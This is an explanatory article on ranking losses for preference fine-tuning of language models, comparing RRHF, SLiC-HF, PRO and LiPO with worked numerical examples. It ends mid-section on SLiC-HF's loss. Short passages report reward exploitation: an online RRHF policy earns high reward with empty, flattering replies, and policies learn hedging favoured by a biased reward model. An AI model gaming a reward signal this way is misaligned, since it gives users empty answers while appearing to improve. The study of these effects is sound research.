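# Ranking losses over sampled language model responses: RRHF, SLiC-HF, PRO and LiPO

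## Training a language model on ranked samples

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This training does not separate good answers from merely probable ones, so developers add further stages, called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three kinds: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning on judgements of which answer is better, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Training with a ranking loss is a form of preference fine-tuning. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, ranks them with a reward model, and trains the language model to give higher-ranked responses higher probabilities.

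RRHF, SLiC-HF, PRO and LiPO are methods from 2023 and 2024 that follow this recipe with different losses. The policy is the model being trained. The responses to one prompt that a method ranks together form its candidate list, of length K.

### Probabilities, examples and comparisons

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Such products become tiny very quickly, so practitioners add logarithms instead:

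log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here π is the policy, x is the prompt and y is the response, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Each further token adds a negative number or zero to the log-probability, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

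Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the policy to raise the log-probability of a good response, usually one that a person wrote. But the training data typically contains one correct answer per prompt and no comparisons between imperfect ones. To measure the effect of this, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, generated candidate summaries of news articles with BART, a summarization model, and picked out the best and the worst by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. BART assigned the higher probability to the better candidate in 54.8% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

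Human comparisons supply the missing information, and they are often easier to collect than expert answers. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and choose one. A reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns to predict their choices. The usual link between its numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

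Training raises the probability that this formula assigns to the annotators' choices. The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change its predictions.

### Ways of using a reward model

Reinforcement learning was the standard way. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the sequence for summaries of Reddit posts: collect human comparisons, fit a reward model, then optimize the policy against it with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO samples a response from the current policy, obtains its reward, and compares the result with a forecast from another network, the value model. Tokens that led to a better result than the forecast become more probable and the others less so, while a clipping rule limits each change. The full objective also contains a penalty:

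maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π_ref. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

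The first reason is reward exploitation, in which the reward model's score rises but real quality does not. A reward model approximates human judgement imperfectly, and training favours any text that scores well, including text that scores well by mistake. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, found a clear case in a variant of their method that sampled fresh responses from the policy during training. The average reward rose to 0.34, while the responses that human annotators had preferred in the same dataset averaged −1.24. When they read the output, they found friendly but empty replies, with thanks, assurances that the assistant was glad to have helped, and offers of more help. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, had a KL penalty at every token for this reason, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

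Best-of-n sampling needs no further training of the policy. The system samples n responses, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Yuan and colleagues raised the average reward of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, from −1.18 to −0.97 by taking the best of four responses. However, the system must generate n responses for every answer it gives a user. A ranking loss can be seen as an attempt to do the extra sampling once, before deployment.

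DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. It uses the known result that the policy maximizing the KL-penalized objective above is the reference model reweighted by e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula because both responses answer the same prompt. The result is a loss on pairs of responses that a developer can minimize like any supervised loss, with no sampling during training. The loss still includes the reference model, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as carrying the KL constraint implicitly. LiPO uses DPO's log-ratio to rank candidates, and most later comparisons use DPO as a baseline.

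### From reference summaries to human preference

The ranking approach came from work on summarization. BART ordered candidate summaries almost at random, so Liu and colleagues trained it to order them correctly. They generated 16 candidates for each article, sorted them by ROUGE, and applied a loss to every pair in which the model did not score the better summary far enough above the worse one. The required margin grew with the distance between the two in the ranking. Accuracy on the best-against-worst test rose from 54.8% to 79.6%, and ROUGE-1 on the CNN/DailyMail news dataset rose from 44.29 to 47.78.

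A second result shows more clearly why the order of probabilities matters. Beam search is a decoding procedure that extends several partial outputs in parallel and returns the finished output with the highest score under the model. Widening the search from 4 to 100 beams made BART's summaries worse, because the wider search found poor candidates that the model scored too highly. The same change slightly improved BRIO's summaries. However, a model trained only on the ranking loss lost its ability to generate text, so Liu and colleagues kept the ordinary fine-tuning loss as well.

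A model trained on ROUGE rankings may score well on ROUGE merely because it has learned the metric. Liu and colleagues checked this by ranking the candidates with BERTScore instead, which uses a neural network to compare meaning. ROUGE-1 still reached 47.53, which they took as a sign that the gain did not come from the weaknesses of one metric. The check is useful but limited, since both measures compare a candidate with the same reference text.

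Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) developed a closely related method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. They ranked candidates by how similar the model's internal representations of each candidate were to its representations of the reference, over spans of one, two, four and eight tokens, so training needed no outside metric. This worked about as well as ranking by ROUGE, even when the results were evaluated with ROUGE.

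Zhao and colleagues also compared four losses on four summarization datasets. Every loss improved average ROUGE over plain fine-tuning, by between 3.5% and 4.3%, so the choice of loss mattered much less than using one. The simplest loss, which requires the better response in a pair to lead by a fixed margin, did best, and BRIO's loss over the whole list came third. They sampled responses only once, before the calibration stage, and so avoided the repeated generation that reinforcement learning requires.

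Both methods scored a summary by its similarity to a reference, so they could not reward it for being better than the reference. People had already preferred the output of models trained with human feedback to the reference summaries in common datasets. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) kept the SLiC loss but replaced similarity with the output of a model they had trained on human comparisons. Yuan and colleagues did much the same for dialogue in RRHF, with a simplified form of the BRIO loss and a reward model in place of ROUGE. The reference text was no longer necessary, but the ranking now depended on a learned model that can be wrong.

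### The saving over PPO

Saving memory was a large part of the motive for these methods. PPO, as researchers commonly ran it in 2023, keeps four models in memory: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. If each model has p parameters, PPO holds 4p parameters in memory and SLiC-HF holds p, according to Zhao and colleagues. For 11-billion-parameter models stored at two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 88 gigabytes with PPO and 22 with SLiC-HF, not counting the extra memory that training requires. PPO also updates both the policy and the value model at each step, while SLiC-HF updates only the policy.

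Yuan and colleagues report that RRHF needs only one or two models in memory during training. A ranking loss needs no value model because it compares each response with the other candidates. The reward model need not stay in memory either if it has scored all the candidates in advance. LiPO uses a reference model, but its candidates are fixed, so a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once and store them.

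SLiC-HF can also generate samples faster than PPO. PPO updates the policy after every batch and must finish that update before sampling the next batch. SLiC-HF samples the whole training set from one fixed model, so many machines can do the sampling in parallel.

Much of this saving comes from offline sampling, which draws the candidates once before training, and less of it from the ranking loss. The offline version of RRHF trained in 4 to 6 hours on eight GPUs, after another 4 to 6 hours of sampling. With online sampling, where the changing policy supplies fresh candidates, training took about 30 hours and again required a reward model during training. Adding a KL penalty to that version also required the reference model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classifies RRHF as an online method, which can mislead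 because Yuan and colleagues sampled before training in most of their experiments. RRHF also needs extra memory to process several responses to a prompt together, where PPO needs only one.

### The four methods

RRHF and SLiC-HF appeared in the spring of 2023. For RRHF, Yuan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, a public set of human comparisons between assistant replies. The SLiC-HF experiments used Reddit summaries and T5 models of 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) then introduced PRO in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, also using a 7-billion-parameter model and the Helpful and Harmless data. They objected that earlier methods split a ranking into pairs and so ignored the list as a whole. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) treated the problem as one of learning to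 rank, the field whose methods are used to order web search results, and tested several of its losses on T5 models. The table includes their preferred version, LiPO-λ.

Each method turns the policy's log-probability of a response into a policy score and applies its loss to those scores. All but LiPO-λ add a supervised term, an ordinary fine-tuning loss on one good response.

| Method | Policy score | Loss | Supervised term | List length K |
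|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Average log-probability per token | Margin loss on all pairs, with the margin at zero | Yes, on the highest-reward response | 6 in the main setting: 4 sampled, 2 from the dataset |
| SLiC-HF | Total log-probability | Margin loss on selected pairs, with a margin of 1 | Yes, on a reference text or the best candidate | 8; also 64 in one test |
| PRO | Average log-probability per token | Plackett–Luce likelihood | Yes, on the best response, with a weight that grows with K | 2 to 5 |
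| LiPO-λ | β times the log-ratio to the reference model | Weighted pairwise logistic loss | None | 8; 3 on one dataset with human rankings |

A margin loss falls to zero once the better response of a pair leads by a set amount. The pairwise logistic loss also shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero. The Plackett–Luce likelihood is the probability of an entire ordering, built by choosing the best candidate, then the best of those that remain, and so on.

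### A worked example

Four invented responses to a single prompt are enough to make the differences between these methods visible.

| Response | Reward | Length in tokens | Total log-probability under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 40 | −60 |
| B | 1.9 | 20 | −24 |
| C | 0.5 | 50 | −50 |
| D | −1.0 | 10 | −20 |

The reward model ranks the four samples A, B, C, D. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A beats B with probability σ(0.1), about 52%, and beats D with probability σ(3.0), about 95%. Best-of-n returns A, though its reward is only 0.1 higher than B's. Ranking the samples by the policy's total log-probability nearly reverses the order, giving D, B, C, A.

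## The two things being matched: the reward ordering and the policy's score

For each prompt, a ranking loss compares the reward model's ordering of the candidates with their policy scores.

### What an ordering keeps

In the running example, the rewards of A, B, C and D are 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and −1.0. Multiplying them by 10 and adding 3 gives 23, 22, 8 and −7. Raising e to the power of each gives about 7.4, 6.7, 1.6 and 0.4. The order is A, B, C, D every time. In general, for any strictly increasing function m,

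r(x, yᵢ) > r(x, yⱼ) exactly when m(r(x, yᵢ)) > m(r(x, yⱼ))

A loss that uses only the ordering therefore has the same value and gradient for r and m(r), even if m differs from prompt to prompt.

Reward models differ greatly in scale. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored eight answers to the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" with two popular reward models. ArmoRM's scores all lay between 0.031 and 0.084, while Skywork V1's differed by more than 20 points. In PPO, a KL penalty that suits one of these models would be far too strong or too weak for the other. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes standardizing the rewards before PPO for stability and to balance them against the penalty. A loss that uses only the ordering of the rewards does not need this standardization.

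Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change their ordering either. The constant also cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and *Poolwise* (2026) notes that it doesn't affect the best-of-n choice. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine this constant, so a reward model may score all the answers to one prompt above all the answers to another for no good reason. PPO's value model has to learn these offsets, which are absent from the ordering.

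If retraining the reward model compresses or shifts its scores, the training signal stays the same for any pair of responses that the old and new models rank in the same order. The size of an outlier also has no effect beyond its rank. Raising A's reward to 200 would change nothing, because A is already first. But a bad response with a mistakenly high reward would still be ranked first.

Yuan and colleagues used comparisons in RRHF because, they argued, comparisons are easier to learn than absolute reward values. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that because developers usually train reward models on pairwise choices, the share of pairs a model misorders is a more natural measure of its quality than the squared error of its rewards. But a low pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high average true reward, since the two responses in a misordered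 pair may differ greatly in quality.

Some options lie between raw rewards and a bare ordering. *InfAlign* (2024), for example, replaces each reward with a number between 0 and 1 that gives its position among the rewards of responses from the reference model. Like the ordering, this number is the same for r and m(r), but it also distinguishes an exceptional response from the best of four poor ones.

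### Near-ties

The ordering places A above both B and D, but it omits that A has a 52% chance of beating B and a 95% chance of beating D. RRHF's loss applies the same rule to both pairs, penalizing each whenever the lower-ranked response has the higher policy score. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists of label values, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), which produce the same ordering. LiPO-λ therefore uses the label values, and PRO has an optional temperature that depends on the reward gap.

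This matters more because reward models can't reliably order close pairs. Suppose the reward model's error on each response is random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in the difference between two rewards then has a standard deviation of about 0.7. For a true gap of 0.1, as between A and B, the model would get the order wrong 44% of the time. The error rate would fall to about 2% for a gap of 1.5, as between A and C, and to about one in 90,000 pairs for the gap of 3.0 between A and D.

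The training labels are also least reliable for close pairs. If annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, 48% of them will prefer B to A, so their labels for such a pair are only slightly better than chance.

Meta's annotators recorded how much better the chosen response was, which makes the effect measurable. In *Llama 2*, the accuracy of both reward models fell steadily as the responses became more alike:

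| Annotators' rating of the better response | Helpfulness model, helpfulness test set | Safety model, safety test set |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The report attributes this to subjective judgements and to the small details that distinguish similar responses. It adds that annotators also agreed with each other less on such pairs, and argues that accuracy on clearly different pairs matters most for improving the chat model. That is a reasonable defence of the reward models, but a full ordering does not give the clearly different pairs priority.

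Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found the same pattern in the Helpful and Harmless data, on which RRHF and PRO were both developed. They trained ten reward models on the data in different random orders and averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair. They then had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest average gap, but on only 54.4% of pairs with a gap near zero. In one of these close pairs, a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and both replies asked what kind of running or program the user wanted. A reward model trained only on such close pairs reached an accuracy of about 50% on the validation set. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but its own errors would be unlikely to produce such a regular decline. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) reports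 a similar pattern in speech, where even the best conventional scoring model had error rates of 40% or more on the closest pairs of recordings.

Newer reward models still often give different rewards to equally good answers. The *RewardBench 2* (2025) benchmark for reward models includes a set of prompts with several correct answers, called Ties. Viswanathan and colleagues used this set to test four leading models, and counted two rewards as equal if they differed by less than a tenth of the spread among the answers to that prompt. The models put good answers ahead of bad ones in 93% to 99% of pairs, but gave equal rewards to equally good answers in only 35% to 45%. Converting rewards to an ordering makes this worse, because a difference of any size becomes a full rank.

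Random errors would partly average out over many prompts, but some of the false differences are systematic, and a policy can learn them. Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models from two kinds of comparison. In 80% of the pairs, the better answer followed the instructions correctly and the worse one did not. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". As reinforcement learning on these rewards went on, policies hedged more and followed instructions less well. The experiment used reward values, not orderings, but an ordering would also place a hedged answer above an equally good plain one whenever the reward model scored it even slightly higher.

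### Longer lists

Four candidates form 6 pairs, eight form 28 and 64 form 2,016. The share of close pairs doesn't depend on the length of the list, because every pair of independently sampled candidates has the same chance of being close. But longer lists contain more close pairs, and a full ordering has to rank all of them. Longer lists also bring neighbours in the ordering closer in reward. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average gap between neighbours is 1.13 for two candidates, 0.69 for four, 0.41 for eight and about 0.07 for 64. With the error assumed above, the reward model would reverse a pair 0.41 apart 28% of the time.

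One remedy is to discard lists whose order is doubtful. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) collected five responses to each prompt from five different models and kept only the lists in which neighbouring rewards were far enough apart. This gives cleaner orderings, but it also removes the prompts that many models answer about equally well.

Another approach is to allow ties. Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model four times on each response with small random changes to its network, use the results to estimate how uncertain each reward is, and treat responses as tied if their rewards probably differ by less than a set amount. For a reward model called GRM, the share of equally good pairs correctly treated as tied rose from 41% to 79%, while accuracy in separating good responses from bad ones fell from 97% to 83%. The loss was smaller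 relative to the gain for Skywork V1, where the first figure rose from 42% to 53% and the second fell from 99% to 97%. In 24 comparisons of reinforcement learning runs, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, the rewards with ties did clearly better than the raw rewards in 10 and about equally well in 14.

Merged rewards would suit some ranking losses better than others. RRHF sums its loss only over pairs with unequal rewards, so it would skip tied pairs without any change to the method. The Plackett–Luce likelihood requires a strict order, although *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts it to orderings that may be wrong.

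### Judging two responses together

A reward model scores one response at a time, without comparing it directly with another. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this was a disadvantage, so for SLiC-HF they also tested a pairwise ranking model, which takes a Reddit post and two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". Their pointwise reward model takes one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" is the reward. They trained both on the same human comparisons, starting from T5 models with 11 billion parameters. On held-out comparisons, the ranking model matched the annotators' choices 73.23% of the time and the reward model 71.34%.

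Reading the summaries side by side may not account for the entire difference of about two points. For the pointwise model, Zhao and colleagues had to label the winner of every comparison "Good" and the loser "Bad", so the same mediocre summary could get either label, depending on whether it was paired with a worse or a better one. Training a Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't create this contradiction, because it uses only the difference between the two summaries' scores.

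The choice between a ranking model and a pointwise reward model also affected the policy. In human evaluations against an earlier 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, annotators preferred the SLiC-HF model trained on the ranking model's choices 66% of the time. They preferred the one trained with the pointwise reward model 56% of the time, which wasn't a statistically significant preference. These human evaluations are better evidence than the win rates of 86% and 82% against the reference summaries, because the ranking model assigned those rates and was judging a policy trained on its own choices. However, both SLiC-HF models wrote somewhat longer summaries than the PPO model, and their advantage largely disappeared after controlling for length.

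Pairwise judgements may not yield an ordering, because a model can prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. SLiC-HF avoids this by running a tournament. With eight candidates, seven calls to the ranking model produce seven pairs for the loss. Later rounds match winners with winners, so these pairs tend to be closer in quality than randomly chosen ones. LiPO instead compares every candidate with every other and averages each one's probability of winning. This takes more calls but gives a consistent order even when the individual judgements are cyclic.

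### Three policy scores

The ordering is only half of the comparison. The four methods use three different scores for a response y of |y| tokens:

- average log-probability, in RRHF and PRO: s(y) = log π(y | x) / |y|
- summed log-probability, in SLiC-HF: s(y) = log π(y | x)
- log-ratio, in LiPO and DPO: s(y) = β · (log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x))

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the log-ratio is zero for every response. To show it after some training, suppose that the reference model assigns A, B, C and D the log-probabilities −64, −25, −49 and −16. With β = 0.05, the value in LiPO's main experiments, the scores are:

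| Response | Reward | Average | Sum | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.5 | −60 | +0.20 |
| B | 1.9 | −1.2 | −24 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.0 | −50 | −0.05 |
| D | −1.0 | −2.0 | −20 | −0.20 |

The sum gives the order D, B, C, A, as before, but the average gives C, B, A, D. The log-ratio gives A, B, C, D, which is the reward model's order. The average puts three of the six pairs in the wrong order (A–B, A–C and B–C), while the sum gets every pair wrong except B–C. RRHF and SLiC-HF would therefore correct the same policy, with the same rewards, quite differently even if their losses were otherwise identical. RRHF would apply no correction to D for now, while SLiC-HF would push D's score down in all three pairs that include it.

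### What each score does with length

The sum favours short responses, so D ranks first even though it is the least predictable response per token. If D's score stayed the same, A would need an average log-probability above −0.5 per token to overtake it, which means raising its typical token probability from 22% to more than 61%. Pairs in which the better response is longer therefore often start out in the wrong order and need large corrections, while pairs in which it is shorter may already satisfy the loss.

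Length also affects the gradient, but in the opposite direction. When the score is a sum, each token counts fully, so A contributes 40 token gradients to an update and D only 10. *TAB-PO* (2026), which trains models to extract structured records from text, warns that long outputs can dominate training this way and bias the model towards greater length. *InSPO* (2025) recommends averaging to avoid favouring short continuations. The two warnings are compatible because *TAB-PO*'s is about the size of the updates and *InSPO*'s is about the value of the score.

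SLiC-HF made the output longer. The fine-tuned model's summaries averaged 23.6 words. Further fine-tuning on the ranking model's top-ranked candidates raised the average to 28.3 words, while SLiC-HF with the same ranking model raised it to 37.5. The summaries that people preferred were also longer, so part of the increase reflects the data. But the ranking loss clearly added to it, and it is hard to say how much of that came from using the sum.

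Averaging removes the direct penalty for length. Each token of A has a weight of 1/40 and each token of D a weight of 1/10, so a change to a single token affects the score more in a short response. However, predictable filler raises the average. If D continued with ten predictable tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.1, its sum would fall slightly, from −20 to −21, but its average would rise from −2.0 to −1.05, moving D from last place to second. RRHF would then have to lower D's score, even though the filler had made its substance no better or worse.

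*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) deals with the same bias in models that construct routes step by step. Its score divides the sum by the length raised to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the sum and 1 gives the average. With a power of 0.5, the order in the running example changes again, to B, D, C, A.

The log-ratio compares each token's log-probability with its value under the reference model, so a long response doesn't start training with a lower score. But changes during training still add up over the tokens. A rise of 0.1 per token gives A's 40 tokens a log-ratio of 4 but would give D's 10 tokens only 1. A longer response can therefore gain a lead with smaller changes to each token. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a version that averages the log-ratio over the tokens.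 Averaging makes the scores much smaller, so this version multiplies β by a typical response length. For two responses of that length, the difference in scores is then the same as without averaging.

### A correct order of scores is not an order of probabilities

Only the sum ranks responses by their probability. With the average, A already outranks D, yet the policy assigns D's exact text a probability e⁴⁰ times as high as A's. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that the two orders must agree when all responses have the same length, but can differ when the lengths vary. The factor is less alarming than it looks, because there are far more possible texts of 40 tokens than of 10, so each long text has a tiny probability even in a policy that usually writes long answers.

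With the log-ratio, the reference model's preferences remain in the policy. Rearranging the definition gives

log π(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + s(y) / β

In the example, A leads D by 0.40 in policy score, which shifts the difference between their log-probabilities by 8 in A's favour. The reference model favoured D by 48, so the trained policy still favours D by 40. A loss that required only the right order would be close to satisfied, even though the worst response is still the most probable of the four.

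Haldar and colleagues derive a condition under which the two orders agree. For each pair of neighbours in which the reference model favours the worse response, β must not exceed the better response's lead in policy score divided by the worse response's lead in reference log-probability. If the scores in the example stayed fixed, β would have to fall from 0.05 to about 0.0038 to meet this condition. The limit arises because β is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model.

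Haldar and colleagues also found that a trained policy can remain far from the desired ordering. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started with a rank correlation of −0.04 with the reward model's ordering (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Training with the Plackett–Luce likelihood on log-ratios raised this to 0.05, and the best of their own losses raised it to 0.15. A 7-billion-parameter model started at 0.44 and reached 0.45 with the Plackett–Luce likelihood and 0.49 with the best of their losses. The training lists had clear gaps between the rewards, so near-ties can't be the main explanation for the remaining disagreement.

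### Common shift

All the losses in RRHF, SLiC-HF, PRO and LiPO-λ, apart from the supervised terms, depend on differences between policy scores. Adding the same number c to every score in a candidate list therefore changes nothing:

L(s₁ + c, s₂ + c, …, s_K + c) = L(s₁, s₂, …, s_K)

Such a change shifts every score by the same amount. If the averages in the example fell from −1.5, −1.2, −1.0 and −2.0 to −2.5, −2.2, −2.0 and −3.0, the difference between any two scores would stay the same, and so would the value of every ranking loss. Margin and pairwise logistic losses are unchanged because they use only the differences between scores. In the Plackett–Luce likelihood, the probability of each choice is e^s for the chosen response divided by the sum of e^s over the responses still available, so the shift multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

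DPO relies on this property to remove the prompt-dependent term from its loss. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* shows that the term also cancels at every stage of the Plackett–Luce likelihood. As a result, the loss does not determine the overall level of the scores.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives an example in which one response has the features (1, 1), another has (1, −1), and the score is a weighted sum of the features. Increasing the first weight raises both scores equally, so only the second weight affects their difference. If the first feature is a polite tone that both responses share, a ranking loss does not directly make that tone more or less probable.

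The effect on the policy of shifting every candidate's score by the same amount depends on which score is used. A shift of −1 in the summed log-probability multiplies every candidate's probability by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. With the log-ratio and β = 0.05, the same shift multiplies it by e⁻²⁰. With the average log-probability, the factor depends on the candidate's length and is e⁻¹⁰ for D and e⁻⁴⁰ for A. The lost probability goes to responses outside the candidate list, whose quality the ranking loss doesn't measure.

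Invariance to reward transformations is separate from invariance to a common shift in the policy's scores. The first means that applying any increasing function to the rewards leaves the loss unchanged. The second covers only adding the same constant to every policy score, since doubling the scores doubles the differences between them and generally changes the loss. LiPO-λ has only the second, because its loss depends on differences between policy scores but is also sensitive to the spacing of the label values. In practice, adding 5 to every reward is harmless, but lowering every policy score by 5 changes what the model writes.

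The reference model does not constrain the overall level of the policy's log-probabilities. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) writes the difference between two responses' log-ratios as the difference between their log-probabilities under the policy minus the same difference under the reference model, which stays constant throughout training. The supervised term in SLiC-HF does respond to the level, because it acts on a single log-probability. Without such a term, the level can drift as a side effect of updates to the parameters that all responses share. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses often rise or fall together, and a long joint fall can ruin the generated text while the ranking continues to improve.

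## Margin losses: RRHF and SLiC-HF

RRHF and SLiC-HF both apply a margin loss to pairs of candidate responses, but they use different policy scores and require different margins between them. RRHF's loss is simpler because its margin is zero.

### RRHF's ranking loss

Yuan and colleagues write p for the average log-probability of a response and sum over every pair with unequal rewards:

L_rank = Σ max(0, p_worse − p_better)

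In the running example, A, B, C and D have averages of −1.5, −1.2, −1.0 and −2.0, and the reward model ranks A first and D last.

| Better response | Worse response | p_worse − p_better | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A | C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | D | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | D | −0.8 | 0 |
| C | D | −1.0 | 0 |

The loss is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.0. D already has the lowest score, so its three pairs add nothing.

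Correctly ordered pairs also contribute nothing to the gradient, which is a sum over the misordered pairs alone:

∇L_rank = Σ (∇p_worse − ∇p_better)

For each misordered pair, the loss raises the better response's score and lowers the worse one's, with the same strength whether the gap is 0.2 or 0.5. A is the better response in two misordered pairs, so the loss raises its score with a weight of 2. C is the worse response in two, so the loss lowers its score with the same weight. B is worse than A but better than C, so the loss lowers its score in one pair and raises it equally in the other, leaving no net change. Since p is an average over a response's tokens, a weight of 2 becomes 0.05 for each of A's 40 tokens and 0.04 for each of C's 50.

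Suppose training could move each score independently. A would rise and C would fall until C met B at −1.2, with A at −1.3. A would then keep rising while B and C fell together, until all three met at about −1.23. The ranking loss would then be zero and would no longer change the scores, even though the policy would not distinguish the best response from the third-best. This is because the loss has no margin, so equal scores satisfy it as well as correctly ordered ones do. In practice, RRHF's supervised term keeps raising A, which breaks the tie.

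This weakness can be useful. The reward model gives A only a 52% chance of beating B, so the preference for A may well be wrong. RRHF's loss raises A's score relative to B's only until the two are equal, whereas a loss with a margin would keep pushing them apart.

Real scores do not move independently, because all responses share the same parameters. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* traces the joint movement of preferred and rejected responses to the inner product of their gradients. The effect follows from a single small training step on one unsatisfied pair. If g₊ and g₋ are the gradients of the better and worse response's scores, and η is the step size, the scores change by approximately

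Δs₊ = η(‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋) and Δs₋ = η(g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖²)

With ‖g₊‖² = 4, ‖g₋‖² = 9 and g₊·g₋ = 5, the better response's score falls by η and the worse one's by 4η. The lead grows by 3η, which lowers the loss, but the better response becomes less probable. This can happen with any loss that depends only on the difference between two scores, with or without a margin.

### Why RRHF has no margin

Liu and colleagues' BRIO loss, which RRHF simplifies, required the candidate at rank i to outscore the lower-ranked candidate at rank j by at least (j − i)λ. The best of 16 candidates therefore had to outscore the second by at least λ and the last by at least 15λ. With λ = 0.1, the loss in the running example would be 1.4, because the margins would add 0.1 each for the A–B and B–C pairs and 0.2 for A–C.

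Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin because they got good results without it and because tuning λ takes time. They published no comparison of the two versions. In BRIO, Liu and colleagues had to tune λ separately for each dataset, searching between 0.00001 and 1. They chose 0.001 for CNN/DailyMail and the New York Times, and 0.1 for XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

Much of that hundredfold difference probably comes from the scale of the scores. BRIO divides the total log-probability by the length raised to a power, which was 2 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.6 for XSum. If every token had a log-probability of −1, a 56-token CNN/DailyMail summary would score about −0.018 and a 23-token XSum summary about −3.5, a ratio of nearly 200. A plain average has roughly the same scale for every dataset, so a margin for RRHF might have needed less tuning than BRIO's did.

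In the original SLiC experiments of Zhao and colleagues, a constant margin did slightly better than BRIO's rank-based margins, and better than margins proportional to the difference in quality. This supports dropping the dependence on rank, but Zhao and colleagues did not try a margin of zero.

*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss max(0, γ − (p_better − p_worse)) for each pair, which is RRHF's loss with a constant margin γ, and has no supervised term. Wu, Huang and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, using margins from 0 to 1. As γ increased, win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers, rose and then fell. The average of p_better − p_worse over the training pairs kept growing, so beyond some point the policy separated the pairs more widely while its answers got worse. On three different models, a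 fixed γ of 0.5 worked about as well as a competing method with two tuned settings.

These results suggest that the lack of a margin hurt RRHF. They aren't conclusive, because Wu and colleagues trained on one pair per prompt and had no supervised term to keep raising the probability of the best response once the scores were equal.

A margin also determines how much of the data affects training. With Wu and colleagues' method, the share of pairs with a zero gradient rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400. They see this as useful filtering, because the policy stops training on pairs that it already separates well. A larger γ leaves fewer pairs with a zero gradient.

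### SLiC-HF's loss

For a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻, the ranking part of the SLiC-HF loss is

L_cal = max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x))

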